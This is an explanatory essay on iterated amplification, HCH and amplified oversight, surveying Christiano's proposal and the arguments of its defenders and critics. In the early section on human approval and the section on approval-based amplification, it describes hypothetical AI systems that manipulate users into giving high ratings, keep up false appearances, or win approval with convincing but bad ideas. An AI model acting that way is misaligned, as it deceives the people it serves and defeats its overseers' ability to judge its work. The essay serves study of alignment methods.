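# Can iterated amplification reach good behaviour that no single human would recognise as good?

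## Amplification, and what it means for good behaviour to go unrecognised

Iterated amplification is a method for training an artificial intelligence (AI) on tasks that people cannot do or judge without help. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described its main ideas in essays in 2016, and in 2018 he and two colleagues at OpenAI tested a first version on small problems. A machine learning system learns what to do from a training signal, which consists of labels, demonstrations or scores supplied by an overseer. The overseer is usually a person working alone, but in iterated amplification that person is helped by many copies of the AI being trained, so the overseer becomes more capable as the AI does.

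Christiano wanted AI systems to improve on human judgement as well as human ability. An AI that did this would sometimes act well in ways that no individual person could recognise as good. It is far from obvious that a method starting from human judgement could produce such behaviour, or even identify it.

### Why human approval is not enough

For some tasks a program can generate the training signal, for instance by counting the score in a game of Go. For others a person can do it, by labelling pictures or judging whether a simulated car drives well. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described a further group of tasks as "beyond human scale", including economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network. Nobody can demonstrate these tasks well enough to serve as a model, or take in enough to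 judge an attempt. The difficulty also grows as AI improves. According to the slides of the Future of Life Institute's *Iterated Amplification and Debate* (2019), human feedback is "not scalable" because once AI systems pass the human level, their behaviour may be too complex for people to judge or perform.

In such a case, an AI trained on a person's approval still learns what looks good to that person. Christiano and his colleagues imagine a system that maximises the satisfaction its users report. Reported satisfaction is easy to measure, and it may be a fair guide to long-term benefit until a capable system tries to raise it. The system may then keep up false appearances or manipulate its users into giving high ratings.

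Learning from real outcomes instead would be slow. A planner who wanted to learn from the long-term health of transit systems would wait ten years for each new data point. Writing down precisely what people want would be a massive project in itself, since a goal like "minimise the probability that the bridge falls down" leaves out nearly everything else that people want from a bridge. Christiano proposed leaving "good" undefined and defining a step that turns one policy (a rule that gives an output for every input) into a better one.

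### One round, and then another

In his own small example, someone has a question-answering system, A, and wants to know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A returns "I don't know". The person has twenty seconds to find a better answer by putting other questions to A. The person first asks how to quantify solubility, and A replies that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. Two more questions to A yield the amounts that dissolve in a litre, which are 360 grams of salt and two kilograms of sugar. The person divides one figure by the other and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt.

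This procedure is called amplification, and the person and the copies of A form an amplified team. Christiano writes A⁺ for the policy the team follows. A already had every fact used in the answer but could not give the answer alone. The person supplied the decomposition, splitting the question into smaller ones, and decided how to combine the results. The team was slower than A alone, since it needed three calls to A and some of the person's time instead of a single call.

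Distillation restores the speed by training a new, fast model on many of the team's answers, until it can immediately identify the more soluble of two substances. The new model then replaces A in the team. In the next round, the person can use a solubility comparison as a single step in answering a larger question, such as why a recipe that dissolves a kilogram of sugar in a litre of water fails with salt. The team's answers to these larger questions are used to train another model, and the process repeats.

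Repeated amplification and distillation improve a system only if two conditions hold. In Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a system of ability X rises to X + a through amplification and falls back to X + a − d through distillation, because the fast model copies the team imperfectly. The first condition is that a is greater than d. The second, from OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), is that the person can name the smaller components of any piece of the task and can do the smallest pieces. For example, someone who cannot defend a whole network can still split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two kinds of attack might interact, and tell whether one line in a log file is suspicious.

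Distillation is needed because the number of questions grows exponentially if copies simply consult further copies. If every question calls for three subquestions, and each of those for three more, a tree ten levels deep has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 questions on its lowest level alone. With distillation after each round, the team never works more than one level deep, because the current model has already been trained to give the answers that the levels below would have supplied.

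DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players of Go, and its successor AlphaGo Zero, which beat AlphaGo, learned by a similar alternation. AlphaGo Zero searched through possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network first suggested (amplification), then trained the network on the results (distillation). The search had a fixed standard to work towards because Go has a winner, but iterated amplification has no such standard. What makes an answer good comes only from how the person chooses subquestions and weighs the replies, so the outcome depends heavily on what that person can and cannot see.

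### Copies of a person and copies of a machine

Much of the argument about amplification concerns an idealisation of the training method. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes presented HCH as one model of a good answer: the answer a human would give with more thought and more resources, here in the form of copies who take on the subquestions. In the basic version, the copies only pass questions down and answers up, while a variant called strong HCH lets them do more.

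Nobody could build HCH, since the tree has no bottom and every copy in it is perfect. The training method of Christiano and his colleagues has one human expert, H, and many copies of a trained assistant, X. Four processes run side by side:

1. H receives a question, puts a fixed number of subquestions to X one after another, and then answers. The system records every step.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H would ask and what H would conclude.
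3. H′ takes over H's role and, together with X, answers a far larger number of questions.
4. X learns to predict the answers that H′ and X reached together.

At the outset X responds at random, so H is in effect working alone, and X picks up the simple answers that H can give without help. With those available H can manage slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer these in turn. H need not see the whole of the material either. If the question concerns the risks in a hundred-page design document, H can look at small parts as needed and hand the rest on in pieces, so that in principle the team reaches a verdict on a document that no person has read through. (In the experiments of 2018 a hand-written algorithm stood in for H.)

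This procedure differs from HCH in three ways. The copies of X are approximations, and their errors can accumulate. The number of rounds is finite. X also learns only the team's answers, not its working, so it may come to solve a problem as a whole, in a way that doesn't resemble the decomposition. Showing that HCH would be wise therefore doesn't show that X would be. On the other hand, Nguyen says that AI systems might be able to divide up work in ways that humans can't.

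Still, people argue about HCH because of a short proof by substitution. The proof starts with the empty policy ∅, which does nothing. Its amplification ∅⁺ is a procedure that uses only H. The next amplification, ∅⁺⁺, uses H and ∅⁺, but ∅⁺ consists of calls to H, so ∅⁺⁺ can be rewritten to use H alone. The same is true of every later round. Under some mild assumptions, the sequence settles on a fixed point that is very similar to HCH. So no number of rounds will achieve anything this ideal tree of humans cannot do. The argument covers distillation only if the fast model does no more than copy the team, and the model need not be trained that way.

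### Imitating the team or satisfying it

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two versions of the method, both of which the phrase "learning from the team" covers. It writes Amp(M) for a human who answers questions with access to a model M. In imitative amplification, M learns to reproduce Amp(M)'s answers. With unlimited data, model capacity and training time, the result is HCH. In approval-based amplification, M proposes its own answers, Amp(M) scores them, and M learns to maximise its score. The result is a tree in which humans alternate with models, and each model optimises for the approval of a human who consults further models of the same kind. This tree is generally different from HCH.

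This choice is decisive for behaviour that no single person would recognise as good. If M imitates the team, the team has to produce the behaviour itself, whereas a team that only scores M has to recognise the behaviour when M presents it, which can be much easier. For example, a person may need some time to find the factors of 8,051, but can check that 83 and 97 are right with one multiplication. Hubinger concludes that if humans are much better at recognising good ideas than at having them, models trained for approval may contribute ideas and arguments that no human would ever have come up with, and the approval-based version should be more capable.

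Christiano leans the same way, calling maximising the overseer's approval his "preferred approach to distillation" in a comment that Nguyen prints. He adds that the overseer must be a team of human and AI, since an unaided human could not understand what the AI was doing at all. In 2016 he guessed that a system trained to maximise an assisted human's evaluation could probably become as capable as its underlying learning algorithm allows, while one trained to predict what the human would say probably could not. The 2018 experiments used imitation, but Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei suspected that in many important applications the model would learn from the team's rewards.

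Scoring extends the method's reach but may make it less trustworthy, because a model that seeks approval can get it with ideas that are convincing and bad. Hubinger thinks the damage is limited where such ideas fail quickly in practice, but where the failure takes years to show, the method would look better than it is for just as long. Scoring each answer by its distance from what the human would have done before seeing it removes the danger, but Hubinger notes that the limit is then HCH again, so the extra reach is lost too. Scoring seems to go beyond imitation only to the extent that an answer can change the overseer's mind, and both good and bad answers can do that.

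The gap between producing and recognising may be narrower than the factoring example suggests. Christiano thought it was probably superficial in the case of arguments, because a group that could reliably evaluate arguments would find it much easier to construct them together. If he is right, a team that can recognise good reasoning is close to being able to produce it, and the two versions of the method will succeed or fail together more often than one would expect.

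### What amplification can reach

Christiano gave the question of how far amplification can go an exact form. Let 𝒜 be the class of policies that one can run efficiently, for example all those that a neural network of ten layers can implement. Write A ⪰ B if, in every situation that could realistically come up, policy A would leave us no less happy than policy B. A policy C is then reachable from A if either

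- A⁺ ⪰ C, so that a single amplification of A is at least as good as C; or
- some policy B in 𝒜 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

C is reachable from A if a chain of policies leads from A to C and each policy is no better than the amplification of the one before it. The intermediate policies must belong to 𝒜, which reflects distillation: after each amplification, everything gained has to fit into a model that runs fast. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from the empty policy ∅.

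An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into a lower group 𝓛 and an upper group 𝓗 such that amplifying a policy from 𝓛 never yields anything as good as any policy in 𝓗. If some policy is unreachable, there is an obstruction, because we can put ∅ and everything reachable from it into 𝓛 and the rest into 𝓗.

The simplest obstruction Christiano describes is artificial. Suppose a person's brain encodes a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn a value of f is to read the string to the person, one bit per second, and ask. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, nobody can read out a string longer than N bits. Let 𝓛 be the set of policies that need f only for strings of at most N bits. A team made up of the person and policies from 𝓛 also needs f only for those strings, because the person hears at most N bits, so the team's policy is in 𝓛 too. Adding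 copies doesn't help, because no combination of them has the values of f for longer strings.

How much this matters depends on what f is about. If its outputs are noise, other noise would do as well. If they contain details of the person's values, Christiano considered the loss tolerable because, even without them, an AI can understand that people want to avoid anything terrible and to stay in control of their machines, and it can learn the rest later. He thought the worst case was an f that contains information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. An AI without that information might lose out to a rival that had it.

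These definitions leave two things open. First, they cover only what the team can match, but a model trained on the team's scores might become better than the team, so a policy on the far side of an obstruction is not always out of reach for a team that only scores. For example, a team that cannot factor a number can still check the factors, but a team without f can neither supply the value for a long string nor check a claimed one. Second, the ordering ⪰ depends on what "we" are happy with. If we cannot see a behaviour's value, it is unclear which judgement the ordering should record, unless it is one we would make under better conditions.

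### Four ways for good behaviour to go unrecognised

There are at least four possible reasons why the person fails to see that the behaviour is good, and a larger team may help with some of them but not others.

A person may fail to recognise good behaviour because it takes too long to check. Christiano and his colleagues work through the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. Judging which is better means comparing their usefulness, costs and risks. Usefulness depends on particular routes and groups of riders, capacity at the bottlenecks and waiting times; cost depends on construction, maintenance and interest on debt; and each of these can be broken down further. An ordinary competent person could assess any one of these items but not all of them in an afternoon, so a single judge falls back on a snap verdict and may reject the better design. Dividing the work among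 copies can supply the time the judge lacks.

The behaviour may also call for more understanding than one person can hold. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there. If a patient has heart failure, kidney disease and a clotting disorder, and a drug for one condition worsens another, the best compromise may look wrong to the cardiologist and, for a different reason, to the kidney specialist. The hospital can still treat the patient because each specialist can vouch for part of the plan and report a conclusion that the others can use. It is less clear what a team should do when a single idea is too large for any member to understand and can't be divided into specialities. Christiano thought this was the most interesting obstruction, and his test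 case was people who have never learned calculus writing a textbook on general relativity.

The behaviour may also rest on patterns that nobody can put into words. An AI that has learned from the records of many thousands of negotiations might advise a client to accept today's offer. The advice could be sound but reflect many faint regularities, none of which would persuade anyone on its own. The AI could then give no reasons that a person could follow. More time would not help the client, and it is hard to see what subquestions the client could ask the copies. Hubinger makes a similar point when he says that imitative amplification would fall short if hard tasks need "intuitive flashes of insight" that trees of humans cannot replicate. A long record of successful advice might earn the AI some trust, but that is evidence from outcomes, which the method was meant to do without.

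Finally, the behaviour may be good by values the person does not yet hold. An adviser who in 1780 urged a plantation owner to free the people he enslaved would have been giving good advice, but the owner would have scored it low, even though he had time to consider it and the argument was neither long nor technical. A team of his copies would start with the same convictions, and would do better than he did only if longer reflection, divided among the copies, led them to abandon those convictions. Christiano had a similar hope for HCH. In 2016 he called it the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", while granting that it had plenty of problems.

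The essay *ALBA*, named after an earlier version of Christiano's scheme, raises a more radical doubt. Suppose a reward function matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones people can think of. A much more capable agent will act in circumstances nobody thought of. The essay grants that the scheme is good in practice, but denies that "aligned" can be defined independently of how capable the agent is. There was a better view for the plantation owner to reach. But if this doubt is justified, there may be cases in which the overseer's values do not settle what would count as good, however long the team reflects on them.

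## The case that a large enough team can reach it

Defenders of iterated amplification expect a large enough team to reach a better judgement where one exists, even if every member is ordinary. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) sets out their reasons. Zhu wrote it after questioning Christiano many times, and Christiano asked for corrections to earlier drafts before endorsing the final one as a reasonable representation of his views. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher later at Google DeepMind, and Ajeya Cotra, whose summary of the scheme Zhu recommends to newcomers, defended much the same position in online discussions. The defenders give several arguments, and a reader who rejects one may still accept the others.

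### Hard insights as chains of easier ones

Zhu starts from the premise that "all difficult and creative insights stem from chains of smaller and easier insights". If this is right, a team can reach a difficult insight even though none of its members has a difficult thought.

Zhu chose research in mathematics as an example, although it looks like a bad case for this claim. To make progress on a problem, a person can think of angles of attack and then try each one, which produces new problems to treat in the same way. Thinking of angles can also be split up: one copy lists features of the problem, and others ask whether they have ever solved anything with that feature. Suppose the question is what the first hundred odd numbers add up to. A good school pupil could do each of the steps needed to answer it. One copy suggests small cases, and others work out 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 +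 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A copy that sees only the list 1, 4, 9, 16 recognises the square numbers. Another copy, whose only task is to find the gap between n² and (n + 1)², answers 2n + 1, which is the next odd number. The copy at the top can then reply that the sum is 10,000 and explain why.

"Easier" needs a definition here, and Christiano tried out a related notion in *Universality and security amplification*. He wanted to protect the members of a team from messages that might corrupt them by giving each member only simple questions. He imagines a person producing questions at random, using any harmless strategy that comes to mind. Half of the time, the person picks a question at random and then picks one of the subquestions that would come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process yields the question Q, the complexity of Q is k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so rarer questions count as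 more complex.

The question when some event happened, for example, comes up if one asks whether the event caused the Great Depression, and also if one asks whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. A subquestion Q′ therefore collects probability from every question Qᵢ that leads to it. If each of those questions has N subquestions, then

µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

Q′ is therefore simpler than the question it came from if no single Qᵢ has more than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the Qᵢ, where N is the number of subquestions per question. With sixteen subquestions, the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about which question it came from.

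Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition. He did not claim that it measures difficulty, and it would be inadequate for that purpose because it depends only on how often a question comes up, so whether God exists would be among the simplest questions.

The claim about chains is also easier to believe in hindsight. Once somebody has found a proof, others can cut it into steps as small as they like and check them one by one. But people who had never seen the whole proof might not have taken those steps in that order. If ten next steps look plausible at every stage, there are 10²⁰ possible chains of twenty steps, and nearly all of them lead nowhere. A team must be able to tell early which chains are promising. That was easy with the odd numbers because the squares showed up after four cases.

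### Time in place of talent

Zhu thinks the search eventually succeeds because reasoners above some threshold are universal. Zhu defines a universal reasoner as one that can do the work of any Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) by reflecting for long enough. Christiano thinks that chimpanzees fall below the threshold and that most humans past some level of intelligence are above it. If the first AI assistant is also above it, more time can make up for any lack of talent.

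Zhu illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. Zhu argues in four steps that a person with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic could prove it alone, given unlimited time.

| Person | What Zhu asks the reader to grant | Time to prove the theorem |
|---|---|---|
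| IQ 180 | Could prove it from arithmetic alone in 2,000 years | 2,000 years |
| IQ 160 | Does in 100 years what IQ 180 does in one | 200,000 years |
| IQ 140 | Does in 100 years what IQ 160 does in one | 20 million years |
| IQ 120 | Does in 100 years what IQ 140 does in one | 2 billion years |

The total is 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years. Zhu suggests that the result seems strange only because nobody has good intuitions about what two billion years of reflection could achieve.

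All four steps are assumptions. Zhu supports only the one about IQ 180, by pointing out that people below that level made most of the progress in mathematics. The three exchange rates have no evidence behind them, but their size matters little. Two billion years is about 730 billion days, and the twelfth level of a tree in which every copy consults ten others has more copies than that. If each rate were 1,000 years for one instead of 100, the total would rise to two trillion years, and the tree would need fifteen levels.

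The argument works only if some finite number of years of a less able person's work can replace each year of the abler person's work, including the year of the best idea. Someone who thinks that certain ideas are beyond a person with an IQ of 140, however long that person tries, rejects this premise, and adding more years does not answer the objection.

"Universal" can also mean two things. In the weaker sense, nearly every adult is universal, because anyone who can follow rules with pencil and paper can execute any program one step at a time. But a clerk who executes a theorem-proving program doesn't have to learn why the theorem is true, and can't say whether the program was a good one to run. Zhu's ladder requires people who are universal in a stronger sense: given time, they find the right ideas and can tell that they are right. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano wrote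 that the method's prospects depend on whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works although humans fundamentally can't understand it.

He did not claim to have settled this. In *Universality and security amplification* he asked whether copies of an overseer deliberately limited to answering the billion most common questions could form "arbitrarily smart groups" or would get stuck. He argued that if humans are universal, some fixed set of questions is enough for any reasoning. One could record a person's answers to them in a lookup table and produce behaviour of any sophistication by consulting the table often enough. All the questions a person could put into words in a lifetime would form such a set, but he thought researchers would have to understand intelligence better than they do to find a small one.

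Christiano accepted that even a universal team would fail at some problems that individual people can solve, because it would lack the necessary knowledge or expertise. He thought this might be tolerable if the AI learned to draw on outside information, including human experts.

### Copies in place of years

The members of an amplified team may work for a day or less, so the defenders' case also depends on many short-lived copies being able to do the work of one thinker who lives for two billion years. Christiano built this idea into an early definition of a person's "considered judgment", which later developed into HCH. Under that definition, the person spends no more than a few days on any single answer, but the amount of thinking behind it is unlimited.

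Shah's model of amplification is simpler. He leaves out distillation and lets each round of amplification double the time he has to think, so A₀ is Shah answering after one day and Aₜ is Shah answering after 2ᵗ days. He compares himself with Issa, the person he was explaining this to, who knows more about the culture of Wikipedia and less about the culture of Berkeley. After a day, Shah already gives better answers than Issa about Berkeley and worse ones about Wikipedia. He expects to catch up with Issa on Wikipedia after enough doublings, and offers t = 13 as a hopeful upper limit. That is 8,192 days, or about twenty-two years, roughly Issa's age at the time.

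But the model describes one man with a continuous memory. Shah acknowledges that extending it to a team requires the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that people can do hard thinking by splitting it into many small, mostly independent tasks.

Cotra's example is choosing where to buy a house. A buyer might consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter, such as safety or the price per square foot. With 200 cities, 30 neighbourhoods per city and 30 features per neighbourhood, there are 180,000 things to look into, which would take one person ninety working years at an hour each. Many copies working at once could do it quickly. One copy examines one feature of one neighbourhood, another combines the thirty reports on that neighbourhood into a verdict, and further copies compare neighbourhoods in pairs, as in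 a knockout tournament. With 6,000 neighbourhoods, the tournament takes thirteen rounds.

This example is easy for a team because the buyer knows from the start which features matter, the safety report makes sense without the price report, and each report fits into a line or two. A person who spent ninety years visiting neighbourhoods would also learn things about living in them that nobody had listed, and might end up wanting a different sort of house.

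Zhu describes a more general way to replace years of one person's thinking with the work of many copies. One copy makes partial progress on a question, then asks another to continue. A chain of copies can then follow a single long train of thought, several chains can act as a team, and teams of teams can do the intellectual work of a company or even of an economy as large as that of the United States. All this depends on what the copies can write down for one another. Zhu thinks that copies who only exchange questions and answers would struggle with work that requires a subject that takes a long time to learn. Strong HCH, in which the copies also share an external memory, might cope, with the copies working on that memory much as ants work in a colony. Zhu is unsure how this would work in detail.

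Shah and Christiano held the long-thinking picture tentatively. When John Wentworth, a critic of the approach, asked where it came from, Shah said he did not really know but guessed he had picked it up from long comment threads involving Christiano. In the same discussion, Christiano said that the picture is right if all goes well, and that nobody knows whether all will go well.

### How much the team has to match

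Shah also thought that safety requires a large team of non-expert copies to be as capable as an expert, by whatever route. In his view, the picture itself need not be literally true. His example was a business owner who needs a contract. Perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ copies of that owner, about 10³⁰, could together draft it as well as an owner who is already an expert. Cotra narrowed the requirement further. Within a larger scheme for keeping AI safe, the only question that has to divide into manageable parts is how good the AI's proposed action is.

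Zhu is similarly modest about results. Zhu's assistants should help people as much as, say, a thousand competent humans working together for ten years, only faster and at much lower cost. That is ten thousand person-years of work, a tiny fraction of what the proof of Fermat's theorem required. The assistants are not meant to achieve centuries of philosophical progress.

This would be enough for many purposes, because most of what experts do is already good behaviour that most people can't recognise as good without help. But if a team of laymen matches a tax lawyer, the tax lawyer could still have recognised its advice as good. To reach behaviour that no human would recognise as good, the team would have to match the AI itself, at least in judging the case at hand. The modest version of the claim then requires about as much as the ambitious one.

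### A move that looks bad

Zhu thinks Go is not very hard for HCH, despite its reputation as a game of intuition, because the copies can search the tree of possible moves. Recognising images is harder, and translation is harder still. Even a very small game shows how a team can prefer a move that its members dislike.

The copy at the top has to choose between moves A, B and C, and C looks bad to it. The opponent has three replies to each move, so there are nine possible end positions. Nine copies each judge one position and report its value to their side.

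| Move | Worth after each of the opponent's replies | Worth if the opponent replies well |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2, 4 | 2 |
| B | 6, 1, 3 | 1 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 4 |

Three more copies each take one move and report the lowest of that move's three values, because a good opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player. The copy at the top receives 2, 1 and 4, and plays C. This takes 9 + 3 + 1 = 13 calls.

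No one looked at C and saw that it was good. The nine copies each saw one position, and the others saw three numbers. The copy at the top can ask for more detail, though. It would learn that A allows a reply that leaves only 2, while the best reply to C still leaves 4, and it might then agree that C is better. If a trained model had proposed C and the team only had to evaluate it, five calls would have been enough.

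The method works only if the end positions are easier to judge than the first one. Suppose the copy at the top disliked C because it leads to a formation of pieces that players consider weak. The copies who judge the end positions share this prejudice and mark all three of C's positions three points too low. The replies to C now seem to leave 1, 2 and 3, so the team values C at 1 and plays A. All thirteen copies have made the same hasty judgement, and adding more copies would not correct it. Small errors do no harm, because if every copy's mark is less than one point off, C still comes out above 3 and A below it.

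Real Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, according to the lecture notes *AlphaGo*, so no search can reach the end of every line. AlphaGo instead looked some way ahead and used a trained network to estimate who would win from there. In March 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, professional commentators at first took its 37th move for a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win. DeepMind later reported that the network trained on human games had put the chance of a human playing that move at about one in ten thousand. Like C, the move looked wrong at first, and the search chose it because the positions that followed looked good. AlphaGo Zero went further and learned without any human games. *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (Quanta Magazine, 2017) reported that it took three days to find advanced strategies that human players had missed for thousands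 of years.

### Whether the comparison with Go holds

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) called DeepMind's Go program a proof of concept for his own strategy, with search in the role of amplification. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 steps of search, guided by predictions of the move it will eventually choose and of the winner. Christiano did not want to use the same search in the real world, because he thought an AI that used it to pursue a simple goal would not keep to what people want. He hoped that giving a well-meaning system more time to think might make it both more capable and better behaved.

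Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that AlphaGo keeps improving because the rules of Go determine who has won. He imagined a different Go program, a network that plays somewhat better the more times it is run on its own output. Suppose engineers train a second network to directly produce the state the first would reach after 100 passes, run it for another 200, and repeat. Even if the original network's moves are aimed at winning, the play can't improve without end unless that network can get arbitrarily better with more passes. Otherwise, the process only reaches the result the original network would have settled on anyway, with no external check on whether that result is any good. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only to the extent that the thing being amplified can already become very smart in the limit.

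Christiano largely agreed. He replied that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long, but he did not find this a strong objection, because he believed that humans, even those with little time, eventually converge to good enough answers to the questions they face. This is the universality threshold restated as a claim about where human opinion ends up. Yudkowsky allowed that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos would ease the difficulty somewhat, but he doubted that copies who live for a day, and who may be less able than Christiano, amount to such a civilisation.

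In a comment on his own essay, Christiano also granted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. Even if two players move at random, their game of Go ends and the rules determine the right winner, but two copies who argue at random about a transit system do not end up with the right plan. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, pointed to a further difference. People measure a Go program's success on one scale, and often don't distinguish between how able it is and whether it has the right aim. A system that advises a government can improve in one of these respects and get worse in the other.

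AlphaGo is therefore good evidence that repeated search and training can produce behaviour that people would not recognise as good. The case also requires that human judgement can replace the rules that determine the winner, and Go provides no evidence for this. That part depends on the claim that people converge on good answers, which Christiano expected but did not test. The claim is more plausible in some fields than in others. A team working on a proof can check each line, which does some of the job that the rules do in Go, but a team weighing the interests of future generations has no comparable check.

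### Google DeepMind's statement of the aim

Christiano never considered the case settled. In 2017 he saw a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that his basic strategy could eventually train harmless agents as capable as the best of their kind. But in the conclusion of *Capability amplification*, which he reposted in 2019, he called amplification less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined. This greatly surprised at least one reader. Zhu reports that Christiano was optimistic about the open problems but did not think the work was anywhere near complete.

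Google DeepMind has since made this aim part of its plans. In April 2025 it published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which addresses the risk of severe harm from highly capable AI and gives a central place to what it calls amplified oversight. The goal is a training signal as good as the one a human overseer would give if that person understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect on the decision without limit. The paper's example of a judgement too hard for an unaided person is the value of a move by AlphaGo.

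Under this definition, when nobody can see that a behaviour is good, the verdict of a human under much better conditions counts. The definition leaves open how to obtain that verdict. Shah and colleagues' main idea is to have AI systems help reveal the reasons, for instance by training two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge. If one copy slips in an error too subtle for the judge, the other should find and explain it. More generally, developers would reduce any question that is too hard to supervise to questions "that we hypothesize can be supervised". Cotra and Shah made the same assumption years earlier.

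DeepMind relies less on this assumption than Christiano did. Shah and colleagues see nothing in current methods that would limit AI to human level, but they plan for systems that match or exceed 99 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the novel risks of superintelligence to later work. They rely on AI improving without large sudden jumps, so that developers can test the approach as they go. They also expect the approach to have flaws, and would monitor AI systems and restrict their access as a second line of defence.

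They also concede that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest that one could model and correct for such a bias. In the small game, this would mean finding out that everyone marks C's positions three points too low. No one could detect that from the copies' own marks, so the correction would need other evidence.

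## The case that dividing the work cannot supply what is missing

Critics of iterated amplification doubt that a large team would succeed even if all its members were honest and shared no bias. They make three separate claims, which people on both sides often confuse. Suppose a town asks an amplified team to design a cheap footbridge. The team may fail because nobody asks how high the river rises in a flood. It may ask about floods and still fail because the site needs a kind of structure none of its members can think of. Or finding the right design may be possible but take more work than the town can pay for.

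John Wentworth, drawing on his experience at start-ups, claims that cheaper copies solve the problem if cost is the only obstacle, and that a wider search may find a missing idea. He puts most weight on a third claim, that if nobody realises a question needs asking, it is unclear what anyone should tell the extra copies to do.

### The division is part of the problem

Wentworth accepts that some work divides well. A car maker can buy bolts from any supplier, because neither side needs to know anything about the other's work beyond the standard bolt size. He calls such a boundary an interface and thinks good ones are scarce, because people are bad at finding a neat way to split a problem unless somebody has already found one. In the solubility example, the division was already known, since the method of comparing the amounts that dissolve in a litre is in any chemistry textbook. With a problem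 that nobody has solved, someone has to find the division first, and that may be most of the work.

Another critic, an engineer, described how dividing work goes wrong in practice. The best fix for his team's laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and the best fix for a chip problem was sometimes realizing that the customer's needs weren't quite what everyone had assumed. A copy asked only which laser meets a given specification can't suggest changing the specification, because it knows nothing about the algorithm or the customer.

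Wentworth argues that people who rely on this method to make advanced AI safe must be able to divide every subproblem they meet, because one they cannot divide without missing something crucial is enough to spoil the result. Listing problems that do divide well therefore doesn't answer him. If 99 of every 100 subproblems divide safely, a job with 100 of them has about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding any failure (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a job with 500 has less than a 1 per cent chance. These figures assume that failures are independent and that any one of them spoils the result, but a team that checks its work would catch some of them.

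One defender of HCH, the unlimited tree of human copies, replied that the top copy need not divide the question. It could pass the question unaltered to something like a scientific community, in which many teams try different approaches and others criticise, summarise and compare the results. The copies could ask about anything ambiguous at every step and spend more than 99 per cent of their effort on checking. Each point in the tree could also be a hand-picked group with good tools instead of a single person. The defender was less confident about iterated amplification, because such elaborate structures would require too many resources in real training.

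Wentworth objected that running such a community well is a rare skill. He complained that whenever someone points out a defect in HCH, its defenders answer that the humans can simply do one more thing, and that by now there must be a long unwritten list of these things. The defender agreed that the list exists and said that this is why the system contains a human, because anyone who could write down the whole list would hardly need a human. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the scheme depend on abilities that nobody has specified, so how well people organise large bodies of work in practice matters a good deal.

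### The question nobody asks

A community that tries several ways of dividing the work can recover from a bad one. It is less clear how it can recover when none of its members thinks to ask an important question. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth imagines asking GPT-N, a future language model, for a cheap and simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, and he shares the plans online without asking whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. GPT-N would have told him that they could, but nothing prompted it to. By the time people discover this, the plans are in wide use and nobody can take them back.

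Wentworth applies the story to HCH and iterated amplification by name. He argues that people want powerful AI for problems too complicated for them to understand, which are also the problems where they are least likely to know what could go wrong. He compares the user to a pilot in an aeroplane where the lever for the flaps looks like the one for the landing gear beside it. Pilots kept pulling the wrong lever until somebody fixed a small rubber wheel to one of the levers. In his view, if the designer deals with a danger, the risk of getting it wrong is taken only once, whereas leaving it to users repeats the risk at every use.

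One reader answered that nothing is safe in every respect, and that accident rates have probably fallen for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous tools. Risky uses might become rarer fast enough for the total to stay limited. If there are 100 in the first year and the number halves every year after that, the total never exceeds 200. The overall risk would still depend on the chance of disaster at each use. It would be about 2 per cent if that chance were one in 10,000, but about 87 per cent if it were one in 100.

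Another reader thought the story was about misuse, since the AI did what its user wanted and the harm came later, from other people. That may be right as a matter of policy, and it would point to remedies such as restricting access to the model. But oversight still failed, because somebody wrongly judged that publishing the plans was a good thing to do.

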